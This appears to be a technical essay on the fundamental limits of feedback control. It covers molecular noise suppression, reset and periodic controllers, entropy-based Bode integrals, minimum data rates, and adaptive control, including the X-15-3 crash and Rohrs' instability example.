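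Lestas, Vinnicombe and Paulsson (2010), in *Fundamental limits on the suppression of molecular fluctuations*, asked how much any feedback could reduce random variation in the number of molecules in a cell. A cell can't directly measure this number. It has to rely on other reactions that the molecules trigger, and those reactions are random too. They found that the lowest achievable standard deviation typically falls only as the fourth root of the number of signalling events, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about 10,000 times as many events.

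A rough calculation shows where the fourth root comes from. Let x be the average number of protein molecules, τ their average lifetime and α the rate at which each molecule triggers signals.

- Counting signals for a time T gives about αxT of them, with a random error of √(αxT). The resulting estimate of x is off by about √(x/(αT)).
- During the same time, random production and loss change the true number by about √(2xT/τ).

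A longer count reduces the first error but increases the second. The two errors have equal variance, x√(2/(ατ)), when T = √(τ/(2α)). This variance falls as the square root of α, so the standard deviation falls as the fourth root of α. If the number of molecules did not change during the count, the usual square-root law would apply, and reducing the standard deviation tenfold would take only 100 times as many signals.

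If a protein averages 100 molecules without feedback, that number typically varies by about 10. By the same estimate, reducing this variation to 1 would require each molecule to trigger about 20,000 signals in its lifetime.

This law assumes that production and loss happen one molecule at a time and without memory, and that feedback changes only the rate of production. It also assumes that the controller and the process it regulates are separate sets of reactions, and that signals occur at a rate proportional to the number of molecules. Parag and Vinnicombe stress that the bounds of Lestas and colleagues are not absolute. The fourth-root bound is tight for this proportional signalling, while the bound for signalling of any form is looser.

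The assumption of memoryless events can fail in practice. Weidemann, Holehouse and colleagues (2023), in *The minimal intrinsic stochasticity of constitutively expressed eukaryotic genes is sub-Poissonian*, studied genes in fission yeast that are always switched on. For several cell division genes, the variance of the mRNA count was well below its mean, which biologists usually assume is impossible for such genes. The researchers could explain this with a model in which the production and breakdown of mRNA each take several steps, which makes their timing more regular. The result does not contradict Lestas and colleagues, whose subject is feedback, but it shows that a cell can reduce noise without more signalling.

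Later theory has identified other tradeoffs. *Hard Bounds on Molecular Fluctuations in Stochastic Reaction Systems* (Yan, Hilfinger and colleagues) reports that reducing the fluctuations of one component inevitably increases those of others, a kind of waterbed effect between molecules instead of frequencies. *A fundamental trade-off among noise suppression, response sensitivity and speed in biological feedback networks* (Kong and Liu, 2026) shows that feedback cannot suppress intrinsic noise arbitrarily without making the network less sensitive or slower. This generalizes what Modi and colleagues found for proportional feedback.

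### From a bound to an evolutionary explanation

Such a bound holds for every controller that meets its assumptions, including bad ones. The glycolysis model with h = 3 has an Ms of 5.4, well above the lower bound of 1.55, and a pathway that natural selection had never improved would also satisfy the bound. Cells' compliance with such a bound is therefore not evidence about how they evolved.

Being close to a limit is more informative, but it has several possible explanations. Selection may have favoured both a steady ATP level and a low metabolic burden from enzymes, as Chandra and colleagues suggest. It may also have favoured only the low enzyme burden, with poor stability as a side effect that rarely did harm. Or the cell may be close to the limit only in the laboratory. Yeast that has just moved from ethanol to glucose has few of the relevant enzymes because it did not need them before,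 so its behaviour in the first minutes may reveal little about the conditions in which its regulation evolved.

Chandra and colleagues' stronger argument concerns the inhibition of PK. This inhibition makes the enzyme more complex, but in their model it keeps the pathway stable at any enzyme level, which could make the added complexity worthwhile. The model shows only that the inhibition has this benefit, though, and it could have evolved for another reason, with stability as a side effect.

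Noise data lead to the same difficulty. *Origin and Consequences of the Relationship between Protein Mean and Variance* found no genes whose protein variance was significantly below the general trend. It offers two explanations: reducing the variance further may require too much energy, as the work of Lestas and colleagues suggests, or cells may tolerate the fluctuations well enough that they don't need to reduce them. The measurements would look alike in both cases, so we cannot use them to determine whether the energy limit has shaped the cell or is irrelevant to it.

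Tradeoffs also depend on the circuit. *Fundamental Trade-Offs in the Robustness of Biological Systems with Feedback Regulation* computed how sensitive five types of feedback circuit are to pairs of their parameters. In circuits where a gene inhibits itself, less sensitivity to one parameter meant more sensitivity to the other. The paper found no such tradeoff in circuits where a gene activates itself, or in a switch made of two genes that inhibit each other. An evolutionary explanation based on a tradeoff therefore has to show first that the circuit has one.

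Experiments could distinguish between some of these explanations. Chandra and colleagues propose mutating the enzymes to change feedback strength, which would show whether stability and ATP levels respond as the model predicts. To test the role of selection, biologists could evolve yeast for many generations under either steady or fluctuating ATP demand. If the tradeoff has shaped glycolysis, populations under fluctuating demand should evolve more enzyme or stronger inhibition of PK, while those under steady demand should lose some of both.

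## Reset controllers and noisy channels: which limits survive nonlinearity

Most of the limits in the earlier sections come from the functions S and T, which exist only if the controller is linear and does not change with time. A controller that switches, resets or varies periodically has no transfer function, so Bode's integral and the interpolation constraints do not apply to it directly. Some of the limits do not hold for such controllers, but others hold for every causal controller, meaning every controller whose commands depend only on what has already happened.

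### An integrator that empties itself

An integrator removes lasting errors, as it does in swimming bacteria. But when the error first reaches zero, the integrator still holds the sum of the earlier errors and keeps driving the plant. The plant's output then overshoots its target until errors of the opposite sign have cancelled that sum.

In 1958 J. C. Clegg proposed an integrator that resets to zero whenever its input crosses zero. If the input is sin ωt, the output climbs from 0 to 2/ω during the first half-cycle, drops to zero and then repeats the same motion downwards. The output's component at the input frequency has amplitude 1.62/ω and lags the input by 38.1°. A linear integrator's output has amplitude 1/ω and lags by 90°, and Bode's gain-phase relation requires that lag in any linear controller whose gain falls as 1/ω at all frequencies.

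Beker, Hollot and Chait (2001), in *Plant with integrator*, gave conditions under which every linear controller for a plant with an integrator must overshoot, and an example of a reset controller that avoids this overshoot.

A linear loop must overshoot after a step command if its output rises too slowly relative to its steady-state ramp error. A ramp is the running integral of a step, so the error after a ramp command is the running integral of the error after a step. If the output eventually trails a unit ramp by E, the total area under the unit-step error is also E. Let the rise time T be the longest time for which the step response stays below a straight line from zero that reaches the target at T. The area under the error up to time T is then at least T/2. If T is greater than 2E, this area exceeds E, so the error must later become negative, which means the output overshoots.

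*Fundamental Properties of Reset Control Systems*, by Beker, Hollot and colleagues, gives an example of a loop that avoids this by using a reset. The plant is 1/s, and the controller is 1/(s + 1) with a state that resets to zero when the error is zero. The loop trails a unit ramp by 1 and has a rise time of 2.35 seconds, above the limit of 2.

Without resets, the step response reaches its target after 2.42 seconds and overshoots by 16%, because the controller's output is still 0.30 at that moment. The reset sets this output to zero, and because the plant only integrates its input, the plant's output stays at the target. The ramp error is still 1 because the error does not return to zero while the loop follows a ramp, so no reset occurs. No linear time-invariant controller can combine this ramp error and rise time with zero overshoot.

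The perfect stop depends on the plant being simple. With an actuator that takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the plant coasts a little after the reset, and the output overshoots by about 3%, compared with 21% for the linear loop with the same actuator.

### Overshoot and the controller's inputs

Unstable plants have a similar limit. If the controller acts only on the error and the plant has an unstable pole p, S(p) = 0 implies that the integral of exp(−pt)e(t) after a step is zero, so the error must change sign and the output overshoots. In *Overcoming overshoot performance limitations of linear systems with reset control*, Zhao, Nešić and colleagues designed a reset law that avoids this overshoot. They say that overshoot in an aircraft's pitch angle can be disastrous during landing.

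Their law needs more information than a linear controller does. It uses the rate of change of the error, the plant's input gain and the sign of the initial error. They prove that it works for plants of relative degree 1 without right-half-plane zeros. The output settles close to the target but not exactly on it.

A linear designer can also smooth the command before it reaches the loop. The integral constrains the error that enters the loop, so smoothing can prevent the output from overshooting the original command. It does not avoid the limit of Beker and his co-authors, because the argument about ramps holds for any linear system between command and output, including one with a filter in front.

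The same distinction applies to an example in *Nonlinear control takes over?* (van den Eijnden, van Eijk and colleagues, 2024), in which a 1 kg mass must follow a step without overshoot and return exactly to its position under a constant force of 0.1 N. No linear controller acting on the error can do both. A hybrid integrator-gain system can, because it integrates at first and then switches to an output proportional to the error, so its stored value falls gradually before the error reaches zero. With the gains quoted in the paper, the linear controller overshoots by only about 0.14%, so the example shows that a nonlinear controller can avoid this limit, but not that the benefit is large.

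Their industrial test, on a wire bonder, is better evidence of practical value. The machine attaches about ten wires per second between chips and their packages, at accelerations above 100 g and with micrometre accuracy. Replacing the linear controller on one axis with a reset controller reduced the root-mean-square error after each movement by 32%.

### What resetting costs

A pure reset integrator outputs zero when the error is zero, so it cannot hold a constant force against a constant disturbance. Its jumps can also excite vibrations. Van den Eijnden and co-authors address these problems by placing linear filters before and after the nonlinear element. In the hybrid version, the second filter is an ordinary integrator.

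Stability is harder to check in a reset loop than in a linear one. Beker and colleagues point out that resets can destabilize a loop that is stable without them. Resets can also stabilize an unstable loop. A reset integrator stabilizes the plant (3.1s + 1)/(s² + 0.3322s − 0.1), while the linear integrator 1/s does not, although raising the linear integrator's gain by 12% would also stabilize the loop.

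Passing Beker and colleagues' frequency-domain test is sufficient but not necessary for a reset loop to be stable. For one family of plants with a parameter α, the loop is stable for α between −6.1 and 1.1, but the test confirms stability only between −3 and 0.

If a rule triggers a reset only when the error is exactly zero, arbitrarily small noise can make the loop miss that condition. *Analysis and Design of Reset Control Systems* (Davó Navarro, 2015) cites this objection from Zaccarian, Nešić and Teel, who proposed resetting whenever the integrator's input and output have opposite signs.

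### Worst-case attenuation and gain margins

In 1986 Pramod Khargonekar and Kameshwar Poolla proved that nonlinear and time-varying controllers cannot improve the worst-case disturbance attenuation of a linear time-invariant plant. A stable plant P with a right-half-plane zero z shows why. Its output is y = d + Pu, where the disturbance d = Ww is a finite-energy signal w filtered by a weight W. The controller may choose u in any way that keeps the energy of u finite.

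Multiplying y by exp(−zt) and integrating over all positive times eliminates the term Pu, however the controller generates u, because P is zero at z. The weighted integral of y therefore equals that of d, which is W(z)/(2z) when w = exp(−zt). By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the magnitude of this integral is at most √(1/(2z)) times the size of y, where size is the square root of energy. Since the size of w is √(1/(2z)), the size of y is at least |W(z)| times the size of w.

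Zames found the same bound for linear controllers, which can come arbitrarily close to it, so a nonlinear controller cannot do better on this measure. It can still respond better to particular disturbances or commands, as the reset controllers do.

Robustness to errors in the plant's gain behaves differently. If a plant has an unstable pole p and a zero z above p, the highest gain at which a linear time-invariant controller keeps it stable is at most (z/p)² times the lowest. Khargonekar, Poolla and Allen Tannenbaum had shown in 1985 that periodic controllers can exceed such limits. For example, let

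dx/dt = x + mu, y = −x + mu,

where m is the unknown gain. This plant has p = 1 and z = 2, so a time-invariant linear controller can tolerate at most a fourfold range of m.

A periodic controller can turn off the control input for an instant every 0.1 seconds. At that instant y is −x, so the controller can read the state without interference from the input. It then holds an input proportional to the reading for the rest of the period. From one reading to the next, x changes by a factor of 1.105 − cm, where c depends on the controller's gain. The loop is stable if cm is between 0.105 and 2.105, a twentyfold range. A shorter period widens this range.

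The controller avoids the zero's effect on the gain margin by measuring and acting at different times, but by the 1986 theorem this does not improve the best worst-case attenuation. The controller also relies on readings taken at single instants, so any sensor noise at those instants affects the input for a whole period.

### Bode's integral without a transfer function

In an approximation that considers one sine wave at a time, resetting also seems to avoid the constraint set by the classical integral. Davó Navarro treats the reset integrator as a linear element with its amplitude and phase for single sine waves, and calculates the integral of ln|S| for the plant 1/(s + 1) as about −0.85. Direct integration of the same approximation gives about −1.4, while a linear integrator would give zero. This S does not give the response to a mixture of waves, because the nonlinear loop's response to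 a mixture is not the sum of its responses to each wave.

Information theory gives a version of Bode's integral that does not use S. *Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) credits Zang and Iglesias (2003) with a nonlinear extension and Martins and Dahleh (2008) with Bode-like integrals for loops with noisy channels. The bounds hold for any causal stabilizing controller, including one that learns online.

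The argument uses entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random signal is. A Gaussian variable with variance σ² has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). A signal's entropy rate is the average entropy that each new sample adds, given the earlier ones.

A sampled loop has output y_k = v_k + d_k, where d_k is a random disturbance and v_k is the plant's response. This response depends on the initial state x₀ and, through the controller, on earlier outputs.

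1. Suppose an observer knows x₀ and the controller. From the earlier outputs, the observer can calculate v_k and subtract it from y_k to get d_k. Given x₀, the outputs are therefore exactly as unpredictable as the disturbances.
2. An observer who does not know x₀ finds the outputs less predictable. The extra entropy equals the information that the outputs contain about x₀.
3. If the plant has an unstable pole p, with |p| > 1, the effect of x₀ on the state after n samples is pⁿx₀. A controller that keeps the state bounded must have cancelled nearly all of this. The observer can repeat the controller's calculations and so determine x₀ to within about |p|⁻ⁿ. This requires at least n ln|p| of information.

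The entropy rate of the output is therefore at least that of the disturbance plus the sum of ln|p| over the unstable poles, so no causal controller can make the output more predictable than the disturbance. Only step 3 uses the linearity of the plant. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) gives a generalization to nonlinear systems that reduces to Bode's formula when the signals are stationary and Gaussian.

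To return to frequencies, suppose that the signals are stationary, so that their statistics do not change with time, and that the disturbance is Gaussian. Its entropy rate is then a constant plus half the average of the logarithm of its power spectrum Φ_d. The output may not be Gaussian, but a Gaussian signal has the highest entropy rate of all signals with the same spectrum. Hence

average over frequency of ln√(Φ_y/Φ_d) ≥ sum of ln|p|.

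For a linear controller, √(Φ_y/Φ_d) is |S|, so the inequality gives the sampled form of Bode's integral. The reset loop also obeys the inequality when it runs on a computer with at least one sample of delay. The reset loop's negative integral for single sine waves does not mean that it can reduce random disturbances at some frequencies without amplifying them at others.

*Three laws of feedback systems* (2014) derives a lower bound on variance from the same reasoning. If the disturbance is white Gaussian noise, the standard deviation of y is at least that of d multiplied by the product of the |p|. For a single-state plant with a pole at 1.2214, as in the magnetic levitation example, the output's standard deviation is at least 22% higher than the disturbance's. A linear controller that makes |S| equal to 1.2214 at every frequency achieves this bound, so no nonlinear controller can do better.

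The spectral form can fail for periodic controllers or during transients, because the signals are not stationary, but the entropy argument still holds. When the spectral integrals are undefined, *Sensitivity Analysis of Continuous-Time Linear Control Systems* (2018) replaces them with rates of mutual information, the information that one signal contains about another. None of these laws limits the overshoot after a single step, where resetting showed its advantage.

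### Minimum data rates

Step 3 also limits how slow the connection between sensor and controller can be. Suppose a plant's only state doubles at each sample and the controller's estimate places it within some interval. By the next sample that interval has doubled. One bit is enough to identify the half containing the state and restore the original precision, but with less than one bit per sample on average the uncertainty grows without limit. In general, the connection must carry more than the sum of log₂|p| bits per sample.

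In continuous time, stability requires at least p/ln 2 bits per second for each unstable pole p. The X-29, with p = 6, needed about 8.7 bits per second, and the 0.375 m stick needs 9.2. Both rates are tiny compared with the capacity of a digital flight computer because they are the minimum for stability alone. A loop running near that minimum would control the plant very badly.

An analog channel with Gaussian noise can carry up to ½ log₂(1 + signal-to-noise ratio) bits per sample, so stabilizing a system with a single unstable pole p requires a ratio above p² − 1. If the state doubles at each sample, for example, the ratio must exceed 3.

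A channel can have enough capacity and still lose too many messages for good control. Suppose each message gives the exact state of the doubling plant, but the channel randomly loses a fraction q of the messages. The capacity is infinite, because an exact real number contains unlimited information. But the variance of the error quadruples with every lost message, and its long-run average is finite only if 4q < 1, so the loss rate must be below 25% whatever the controller does.

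### What advance warning buys

All these results assume that the controller receives no information about a disturbance until the disturbance reaches the plant. Sometimes it can receive that information sooner, for example if a sensor measures bumps in the road before a vehicle reaches them.

In the information version, a sensor that supplies information about future disturbances relaxes the bound by at most the rate at which it supplies that information. Martins and colleagues developed this case in 2007. In the argument above, an observer who also receives the sensor's signal finds the disturbances more predictable by that amount. One bit per sample lowers the average of ln√(Φ_y/Φ_d) by at most ln 2, so at best it halves the geometric average of the amplification. An unstable plant still raises the bound by the sum of ln|p|.

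A right-half-plane zero limits how much even a perfect warning of a disturbance can help. If the controller knows the disturbance T seconds in advance, it can act before the disturbance arrives. The derivation of the attenuation bound then includes those T seconds, when exp(−zt) is larger than it is later, and the bound falls from |W(z)| to |W(z)| exp(−zT). For Zames's case with the weight 0.5 + 0.05/s and a zero at 0.2, five seconds of warning lowers the bound from 0.75 to 0.28. A slower zero requires a longer warning for the same reduction.

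### Cheap control and unstable zero dynamics

Nonlinear plants can behave as if they had a right-half-plane zero, even though they do not have zeros. The zero dynamics of a plant are its internal motion while the controller holds the output exactly at its target. In the glycolysis model, the zero dynamics are unstable because the intermediates diverge while ATP stays constant.

In *Feedback limitations in nonlinear systems* (1999), María Seron and three co-authors studied how small the tracking error can be when control effort is barely penalized, a setting known as cheap control. For the plants they considered, the integral of the squared error can be made arbitrarily small if the zero dynamics are stable. If the zero dynamics are unstable, the controller has to move the output away from its target to stabilize them. The smallest possible value of the integral is then the minimum energy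 needed to stabilize the zero dynamics, with the output treated as their control input.

A plant whose zero dynamics have one variable ζ makes this concrete. Suppose

dζ/dt = f(ζ) + y,

where y is the output's deviation from its target and f pushes ζ away from zero. Let V(ζ) be four times the integral of f from 0 to ζ. Differentiating V and completing the square shows that, for any y that brings ζ from ζ₀ to zero,

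∫y² dt = V(ζ₀) + ∫(y + 2f(ζ))² dt.

The second term cannot be negative, so the squared error is at least V(ζ₀) whatever controller produces y, even if the controller is nonlinear and has access to the exact state and an exact model of the plant.

With f = zζ, the floor is 2zζ₀². After a unit step in the command, ζ starts 1/z from its new equilibrium, so the floor is 2/z, the value Schuster gives for linear plants. For f = ζ + ζ³, the floor is 2ζ₀² + ζ₀⁴. This is within 1% of the linearized plant's floor at ζ₀ = 0.1, but at ζ₀ = 2 it is 24 instead of 8. A linear analysis can therefore badly underestimate the difficulty of a large manoeuvre, or overestimate it if f flattens out away from zero.

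Advance warning helps here as before. In the linear case, a controller that receives the step signal T seconds early can start moving ζ towards its new equilibrium, which reduces the minimum squared error to (2/z) exp(−2zT).

### Sorting the limits

The results differ in which plants they cover, which controllers they bind and how they measure performance:

| Limit | Plant | Controllers bound | Performance measure | What relaxes it |
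|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced overshoot | Linear with an integrator | Linear, time-invariant | Overshoot at a given rise time and ramp error | Resetting |
| Gain range (z/p)² | Linear with an unstable pole and a zero | Linear, time-invariant | Range of stable gains | Periodic control |
| Attenuation bound \|W(z)\| | Linear, stable, with a zero | All causal | Worst-case energy gain | Advance warning |
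| Entropy-rate law | Linear, with nonlinear extensions | All causal | Unpredictability of the output | Information about future disturbances |
| Minimum data rate | Linear, unstable | All causal | Stability | Slower unstable poles |
| Cheap-control floor | Linear or nonlinear, with unstable zero dynamics | All causal | Integral of squared error | Advance warning |

Nonlinear control is most promising for the first two rows, where the limit comes from the form of the controller.

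Recent work on such controllers tries to preserve the tools engineers use for linear loops. For the wire bonder, van den Eijnden and his co-authors used a sensitivity function that gives the largest error caused by each sine wave, including the higher frequencies that resetting generates. They predicted this function from measured frequency responses, and the experiment confirmed that slow errors shrank as expected. They also describe a graphical stability test in which a curve similar to Nyquist's must stay to the right of a tilted line. The curve's distance from the line serves as a robustness margin.

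This kind of sensitivity function is useful only if the loop settles into the same response to a given sine wave from any starting state. *Frequency Domain Stability and Convergence Analysis for General Reset Control Systems Architecture* (2025) addresses both this requirement and stability for a broad class of reset loops.

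## The X-15 crash and Rohrs' example: adaptive controllers and the limits of learning

An adaptive controller changes its own gains while it runs, using the error it measures. If it can identify the plant, it doesn't have to sacrifice performance to guard against other possible plants, which seems to avoid many of the earlier tradeoffs. But it has to learn while the loop is running, and its rule for updating the gains relies on a model that can also be wrong.

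### The loss of X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew nearly 200 times between 1959 and 1968. Its control surfaces had a strong effect in dense air but very little near the top of its flights, so no single gain suited the whole flight. Two of the three aircraft had conventional controllers with fixed gains. The third, X-15-3, had an adaptive controller, the Honeywell MH-96.

Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, describe how the MH-96 worked. It compared the aircraft's rates of rotation with those of a simple model and multiplied the difference by a variable gain. A filter picked out oscillations of about 0.5 Hz in the controller's output, where instability would first appear. The controller reduced the gain when these oscillations exceeded a threshold and raised it otherwise. This deliberately kept the loop close to instability, where performance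 was best. Pilots rated X-15-3 at least as highly as the other two aircraft, especially during re-entry.

On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded control as Michael Adams climbed through 85,000 feet. A planned wing-rocking manoeuvre became excessive, and the aircraft's heading began to drift. At its peak altitude of 266,000 feet, it pointed 15° to the right of its path. It then turned further until it was flying sideways, and entered a spin at Mach 5. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but into an upside-down dive at Mach 4.7. The MH-96 then began to oscillate, which prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet under loads of 15 g vertically and 8 g sideways, and Adams died.

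The controller began oscillating only after the aircraft had drifted off its heading and spun, though the oscillation may have taken away Adams's final chance to recover. A photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base, *X-15 in flight*, nonetheless quotes a NASA report that blames "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, Adams may have played down how severe his vertigo was. The accident board recommended screening pilots for vertigo and giving the control room a heading indicator. *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, a later NASA analysis based on reconstructed flight data, also found oversights in the design of the pilot-machine interface.

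Dydek and her co-authors did not have flight data from the accident, so they simulated it. They modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one of the two surfaces that control pitch and roll. The simulated aircraft drifted, paused at a heading error of about 15°, spun, and showed the oscillation in the adaptive gain. But an 80% loss is a strong assumption for a disturbance recorded as slight. The simulated aircraft also did not rock its wings excessively and never recovered from its spin, so its oscillation arose under different conditions from those of the real flight. The simulation shows one way the accident could have happened.

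They also replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that has a proof of stability, and the simulated aircraft completed its manoeuvre despite the same failure. They conclude that such a controller would have flown every X-15 mission safely. That goes beyond the evidence, because they designed the controller for exactly this kind of failure. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky returned to the case in a longer article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010).

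### An update law with a proof

By 1980, control theorists had update laws that provably worked for any plant of a given form. Suppose the designer models the plant as 2/(s + 1) but does not know the numbers 2 and 1. The output y should follow a reference model, 3/(s + 3), whose output is yₘ. The controller is

u = k_y y + k_r r,

and the values k_y = −1 and k_r = 1.5 would make the match exact. The controller does not know these values either, so it adjusts both gains using the error e = y − yₘ:

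dk_y/dt = −ye, dk_r/dt = −re.

To see why this works, substitute the controller into the plant. The error then obeys

de/dt = −3e + 2(k_y + 1)y + 2(k_r − 1.5)r.

Let V = e² + 2(k_y + 1)² + 2(k_r − 1.5)². When we differentiate V, the terms containing y and r cancel, leaving dV/dt = −6e². V never grows, so the error and both gains stay bounded, and the error goes to zero for any bounded reference. The same argument works for other values of the plant's two numbers, provided the designer knows the sign of the plant's gain.

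More general versions of the proof require the designer to know more about the plant. For a sampled plant in the "ideal case", *Adaptive Control* (2024) lists the delay, upper bounds on the degrees of the plant's polynomials, and the sign of its leading input coefficient. In continuous time, the corresponding assumption is that the designer knows the relative degree. Real plants rarely satisfy it, because actuators, sensors and structures add fast dynamics that the model leaves out.

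### Rohrs' example

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when the assumption fails. Two of the four researchers were Michael Athans and Gunter Stein, who had worked on the robustness of LQG control. They later corrected errors in their simulations, and the example reached its final form in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985). The real plant is

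[2/(s + 1)] · [229/(s² + 30s + 229)].

The second factor is a pair of fast, well-damped modes that the designer neglected. They would do little harm with fixed gains. At k_y = −1, the loop's Ms is only 1.2, and it remains stable until k_y reaches about −17.

The simulations started from k_y = −0.65 and k_r = 1.14, where the loop with fixed gains is stable:

| Reference r | Disturbance at the output | Result |
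|---|---|---|
| 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t | none | unstable |
| 0.3 + 2 sin 8t | none | no instability |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 16.1t | unstable |
| 2 | 0.5 sin 8t | slow drift, then unstable |
| 0 | 3, constant | slow drift, then unstable |

In the first run, y and e both contain a sine wave at 16.1 rad/s. The update law integrates the constant part of their product, so the gain grows steadily. The controller multiplies this gain by y, which adds a sine wave of growing amplitude to the input. The loop's response lags by 180° at 16.1 rad/s, so the correction reinforces the oscillation instead of reducing it. The loop became unstable while its gains were still well inside the range that would be safe if they were constant. In the second run, at 8 rad/s, the lag was only 133° and the loop showed no instability.

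The last run shows the drift most simply. With r = 0, the reference model's output is zero, so e equals the measured output y and the update law becomes dk_y/dt = −y². The gain can therefore move in only one direction. Write K for −k_y. The loop reduces a constant disturbance of 3 to 3/(1 + 2K), so

dK/dt = 9/(1 + 2K)².

By this equation, K reaches the stability limit of 17 after about 800 seconds. Rohrs and his co-authors plotted a run of about 1,100 seconds that also shows a long quiet period followed by instability. A disturbance a tenth as large would still destabilize the loop, but it would take a hundred times as long.

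During those 800 seconds the output error shrinks from 1.3 to 0.09, so the controller appears to be improving. Meanwhile Ms rises to 3.3 at K = 8.5 and then grows without limit. The update law keeps raising the gain because that reduces the error. In the nominal model, for which the proof holds, a higher gain has no drawback, as with the plant 1/(s + 1) in the first section, so the model does not show the loss of robustness.

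*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) explains the drift as a form of wind-up. The update law is an integrator, so it accumulates the effect of a persistent disturbance.

The reference determines what the controller can learn from the data. In a commentary printed with the paper by Rohrs and colleagues, Åström notes that a constant reference leaves a line of equilibrium gains. In this example, any pair with k_r = 0.5 − k_y gives the right steady output. The controller cannot use the data to distinguish between these pairs, so a disturbance can push the gains along the line until the loop fails.

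Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues concluded in the 1983 version of their paper that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 paper they were milder and accepted using the algorithms where a known stable controller can take over. In MIT's *Adaptive Control* (1988), a final report to the Office of Naval Research, the group called its own impact on the field significant and controversial.

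### Repairs and their costs

Rohrs and colleagues found that filtering the output does not remove the instability, and filtering the error only lowers the reference frequency that causes it. Four other repairs work better, but each has a drawback.

A dead zone stops the adaptation whenever the error is smaller than a threshold. For the constant disturbance of 3, a threshold of 0.5 would stop the drift at K = 2.5, where Ms is 1.4, but the controller would not adapt to reduce errors below 0.5. The designer also has to know roughly how large the disturbances are, because with a threshold below 0.086 the gain would pass 17 before adaptation stopped.

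Leakage adds a term that pulls the gain back towards zero or another preset value, so that dk_y/dt = −ye − σk_y. With σ = 0.1, the drift again stops at K = 2.5. But the controller loses what it has learned whenever the output stays near zero, and even without a disturbance its gains no longer settle at the values that would give an exact match. On an unstable plant, the gain can leak away until the loop becomes unstable, and the controller relearns it only after the output has grown.

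Projection stops the gain at a fixed bound. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (2013), Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues proved that this keeps all signals bounded for a specified class of neglected dynamics that includes Rohrs' example. They set the bound at 16.7, just below the limit of 17, and held k_r at 1.5. With the reference 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t, projection kept the signals bounded in a loop that was otherwise unstable.

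Bounded signals do not guarantee good control, though. In that run k_y ended up between −15 and −16.7, in the layer next to the bound, where a loop with constant gains has an Ms between 17 and about 110. With a constant reference of 10, the gain moved in and out of this layer indefinitely. A bound of 3 would keep Ms at about 1.5, but then the controller could not handle a plant that needs a larger gain. Projection therefore requires the kind of prior knowledge that adaptation was supposed to replace. The designer must know a range of gains wide enough for every plant the controller may meet and narrow enough to keep the loop robust to the neglected modes.

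The fourth repair is to control the excitation. A reference with enough variation at low frequencies leaves only one pair of gains that fits the data, which counteracts the drift. The designer has to keep the reference away from frequencies where the neglected modes matter, and may have to disturb the plant with probing signals. Rohrs and colleagues warn that the modelling errors such a loop tolerates may still be extremely small, and call excitation part of "a delicate engineering tradeoff". If the designer cannot choose the reference, Åström suggests monitoring it and, when it contains too little information, either adding perturbations or switching off the adaptation.

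Later guarantees show similar tradeoffs. According to *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021), Cusumano and Poolla showed in 1988 how to design adaptive controllers with a finite worst-case gain. But their bounds on this gain grow so fast with the uncertainty about the plant's parameters that the guaranteed robustness is negligible. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability if the neglected part of the plant is small enough relative to the signals. It notes that a larger neural network may shrink the neglected part by fitting the plant better, but may also reduce how large the proof allows that part to be.

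### The Xie–Guo limit

These failures concern particular update laws, so a better learning algorithm might avoid them. In 2000, Liang-Liang Xie and Lei Guo found a limit that applies to every algorithm. Their plant is

y(t+1) = f(y(t)) + u(t) + w(t+1),

where w is a bounded disturbance and the function f is unknown. If f were known, u = −f(y) would cancel it, and the output would equal the disturbance. The difficulty here comes entirely from ignorance, unlike the limits for known nonlinear plants in the previous section.

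The controller knows only how steep f can be over long distances. Guo, in *Exploring the Capability and Limits of the Feedback Mechanism*, a survey of this work, defines the steepness as

‖f‖ = lim (α → ∞) sup over x and y of |f(x) − f(y)|/(|x − y| + α).

This equals the smallest slope L for which, given any slightly larger slope ℓ, some finite constant A satisfies |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ ℓ|x − y| + A for all x and y. The constant A allows f to jump and wiggle by bounded amounts. For example, 2x + 50 sin(x³) has a steepness of 2. The class F(L) contains all functions with a steepness of at most L. Xie and Guo proved that a single feedback law can keep the output bounded for every f in F(L) exactly when

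L < 3/2 + √2 ≈ 2.91.

A simple law achieves this. At each step, the controller finds the earlier output closest to the current one and assumes that f has the same value at both outputs. It then chooses u to send the next output to the middle of the range visited so far. When the outputs are close together, the controller can switch to following a reference.

We can see where the number comes from by ignoring the disturbance and A, which matter little once the range is large. Suppose y(t) lands outside the earlier range, at a distance δ from its nearer end, and thereby widens the range to B. The estimate of f is off by at most Lδ, so the next output lands within Lδ of the middle. It can therefore extend the range by at most Lδ − B/2. Since δ is the latest increase in B, the fastest possible growth is

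B(t+1) = (L + ½)B(t) − L B(t−1).

Growth by a constant factor λ requires λ² − (L + ½)λ + L = 0. For L above 1, this equation has real solutions only if (L + ½)² ≥ 4L, or L ≥ 3/2 + √2. Below that value the solutions are complex, so B cannot keep growing, and the output must eventually fall inside the range. Each time it does, it splits a gap between earlier outputs, which improves later estimates. The full proof shows that the range then permanently stops expanding.

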